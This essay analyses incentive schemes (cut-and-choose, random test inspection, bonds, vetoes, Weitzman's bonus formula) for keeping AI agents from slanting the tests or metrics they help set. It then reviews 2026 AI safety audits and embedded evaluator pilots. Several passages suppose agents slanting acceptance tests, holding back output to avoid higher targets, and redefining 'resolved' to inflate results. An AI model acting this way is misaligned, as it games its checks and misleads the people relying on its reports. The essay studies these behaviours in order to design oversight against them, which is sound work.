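The agent can do no better than zero, and it gets zero only by naming a fair price.

This cut-and-choose method protects a trader who has read the rule, but not one who has read only the title. Suppose the agent knows that previews count and puts the chance of YES at 95%, while the other trader assumes that only a public launch counts and puts it at 30%. The agent prices YES at $0.31. The other trader thinks that is slightly too high and takes NO, leaving the agent with YES shares worth $0.95 on average.

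Cut-and-choose also fails when only one party receives a score. If an agent writes two acceptance tests and the client chooses between them, the agent can slant both. Cryptographers use a version that works better here, in which one party prepares many items, the other opens some at random, and they use the rest only if the opened ones are sound.

Suppose an agent submits 20 tests for its work. The client picks ten at random, studies them closely, and rejects the whole set if any is slanted. If one test is slanted, there is a 50% chance that the client doesn't pick it. If two are slanted, the chance that the client picks neither is 24%, and if five are, the chance that it picks none of them is 1.6%. The agent might therefore get away with slanting one or two tests, but probably not five. The client has to study only half the tests, but it must be able to recognise a slanted one. If it uses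 an instance of the agent's own model as the inspector, the inspector may miss mistakes that it shares with the agent.

Another method is to have the agent write the question before it knows which side it will take. In the Acme example, the agent bought 300 YES shares at M0.40 and made M180 before fees. Suppose the site had tossed a coin after the agent wrote the question, and required the agent to buy 300 shares of whichever side came up. On NO, it would have lost the M180 it paid. Its average gain would have been zero, so it would have had no reason to hide anything in the description. The method works only if the agent can't refuse the side it doesn't want or trade through another account.

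Two agents that exchange work could do something similar by agreeing on an acceptance test before they find out which of them will do the job and which will pay for it. A lax test would then be as likely to hurt each agent as to help it. But if both agents have the same owner, or expect to pass the cost on to a customer, neither loses anything by being lax. The method also wouldn't work for benchmarks, because there is no second role to assign and the agent writing the test knows it will take it.

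The author could also post a bond, as on Augur, and lose it if the question turns out to be slanted. Suppose slanting a question would gain the author $*G*, and a judge has a chance *d* of catching it, in which case the author loses both the gain and the bond. Slanting doesn't pay if the bond is larger than

*G*(1 − *d*)/*d*.

To deter an author who would gain $200 from a slanted question, the bond has to exceed $200 if the judge catches half of slanted questions, and $800 if it catches a fifth. The bond therefore has to grow with the author's stake, and Augur's bond did not.

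A large bond needn't cost honest authors much in forfeits. If 4% of an honest author's questions are flawed by accident and the judge catches a fifth of those, an $800 bond costs $6.40 per question on average. Tying up the money costs more, since an author with 1,000 open questions would need $800,000 in deposits. A bond can also give an author a reason to pay for a second reader, but it can't make the author notice a misreading they both share.

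The last option is to let a third party veto the question. As in the budget votes Romer and Rosenthal studied, the strength of a veto depends on what happens after it is used. A client who can only approve the agent's test or cancel the project is in a weak position. The client is better off if a veto triggers a standard test, because the agent then has to offer a test at least as good as the standard one.

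### Weitzman's bonus scheme

Soviet factory managers influenced their own output targets. A factory's bonus depended on meeting its target, so managers told planners that they couldn't produce much. A reform that began in 1971 let each enterprise choose its own target, but changed the bonus so that an enterprise earned the most by choosing an honest one. Weitzman (1976) worked out the mathematics in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

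Suppose a company pays an agent to resolve customer complaints and lets it set its own monthly target, *T*. The agent earns $0.50 for each complaint in the target, plus $0.30 for each one above it, or minus $0.70 for each one it falls short. If the agent knows it will resolve 100 complaints, its choices look like this:

| Target | Pay for the target | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $40 | +$6 | $46 |
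| 100 | $50 | None | $50 |
| 120 | $60 | −$14 | $46 |

If *y* is the number of complaints the agent resolves, all these totals follow from

pay = 0.5*y* − 0.2|*y* − *T*|.

The agent loses $0.20 for every complaint its target is off by, in either direction. It always earns more by resolving more complaints, so it has no reason to hold back to hit the target.

If the agent is unsure how many complaints it will resolve, its best target depends on the three rates. Let *α* be the rate for each unit above target, *β* the rate for each unit in the target, and *γ* the penalty for each unit short. Raising the target by one gains *β* − *α* if the agent would have exceeded it anyway, and loses *γ* − *β* if not. The two balance when

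P(*y* ≥ *T*) = (*γ* − *β*)/(*γ* − *α*).

With rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, this probability is 0.5, so the agent should choose its median forecast, the number it is as likely to exceed as to miss. If the company needs a safer promise, it can raise the penalty to $1.30. The agent then does best with a target it has an 80% chance of meeting.

Weitzman recommends basing the rate *β* on the value of a unit promised in advance, *α* on the value of an unexpected extra unit, and *γ* on the harm done by each unit of unexpected shortfall. A company that hires temporary staff at short notice to cover missed complaints would therefore want a high *γ*.

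The scheme is weaker when the company uses past results to set later targets. In the Soviet version, planners set a tentative target with a bonus attached, and the bonus rose or fell as the enterprise moved away from that target. Suppose the company does the same and responds to a good month by raising the tentative target by ten complaints without raising the bonus. The agent then earns $5 less for the same work in each month the higher target lasts. It can avoid that loss by resolving ten fewer complaints in the good month, which means giving up $5 then. Holding back is profitable if the higher target would have lasted more than one month.

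Economists call this the ratchet effect. Weitzman left it out of the formal model, but expected the reform to reduce it because the planners intended to fix the terms for five years at a time. Snowberger (1977), in a comment also titled *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began to analyse it over two periods. Grigoriadis concludes in lecture slides that the scheme didn't work in practice because planners raised the next target. A company could avoid the problem by basing an agent's tentative targets on other agents' results, but this wouldn't work if those agents ran on the same model and held back in the same way.

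The scheme fails if the agent also chooses how its performance is measured. Suppose the company originally counted a complaint as resolved when the customer confirmed it, and the agent could resolve 100 a month. The agent then redefines "resolved" to include every complaint it closes, which raises the figure to 400. It sets a target of 400, meets it exactly and earns $200 instead of $50, though the customers are no better off. The formula doesn't prevent this because it rewards honest targets for *y*, as this one was, and Weitzman takes *y* as given.

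The Brier score has the same limitation, since it rewards honest forecasts only if someone else sets the question. An actor can safely choose a target or a probability as long as it doesn't choose what that number measures.

### Who writes the tests for AI developers

AI companies that hire outsiders to check their safety often still choose the standards used in the check. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to have four layers of safeguards: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone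 involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

Under this arrangement, the company writes the controls and the auditor judges whether they work. An auditor could find that every control does what the company intended, even if the company left out an important risk.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

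Since the auditors are due a month before the standards, they could comment on drafts and ask for missing tests. That would give an outsider some say in the questions, but it could compromise the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the objectivity of an evaluator that helped design the controls under review deserves scrutiny. To avoid this problem, one firm could advise on the standards and another could carry out the audit.

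Desai mainly complains that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined. A company can easily influence its result by narrowing the scope of the audit, even if the auditor is completely honest about the few things it examines.

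Outside auditors may also use standards that companies helped to write. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with input from several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms. Consulting companies is reasonable because they know things about their systems that an outsider would miss. The risk that they will shape the standards in their own favor is smaller when many companies contribute and someone else makes the final decision, as in a mixed pool.

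Some evaluators now work inside the companies, where they can see more than an outside auditor would. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. OpenAI wrote those tests, so Transluce will be reviewing the questions as well as the answers.

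Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader investigation, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or their successors'. They will ask whether training encourages this, whether evaluations can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers may be able to tell which questions Apollo couldn't pursue.

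Access affects which questions an evaluator can ask. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but thinks the pilot falls short of the promise. Anthropic has started giving a METR team employee-like access and will let METR publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

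Evaluators have proposed stronger protections for their own choice of questions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. It also says that companies shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods, and that evaluators need reliable funding even after unflattering results. Several signatories run evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the outcome. Still, without such protections, an evaluator has a reason to avoid the questions a company least wants asked.

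Even a well-protected evaluator has to be able to write good tests. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. An auditor with limited expertise could let the company's engineers and models propose tests, add some from other evaluators, and draw the final set at random once the company has finished preparing the model. This would use the company's knowledge without letting it choose which tests count.
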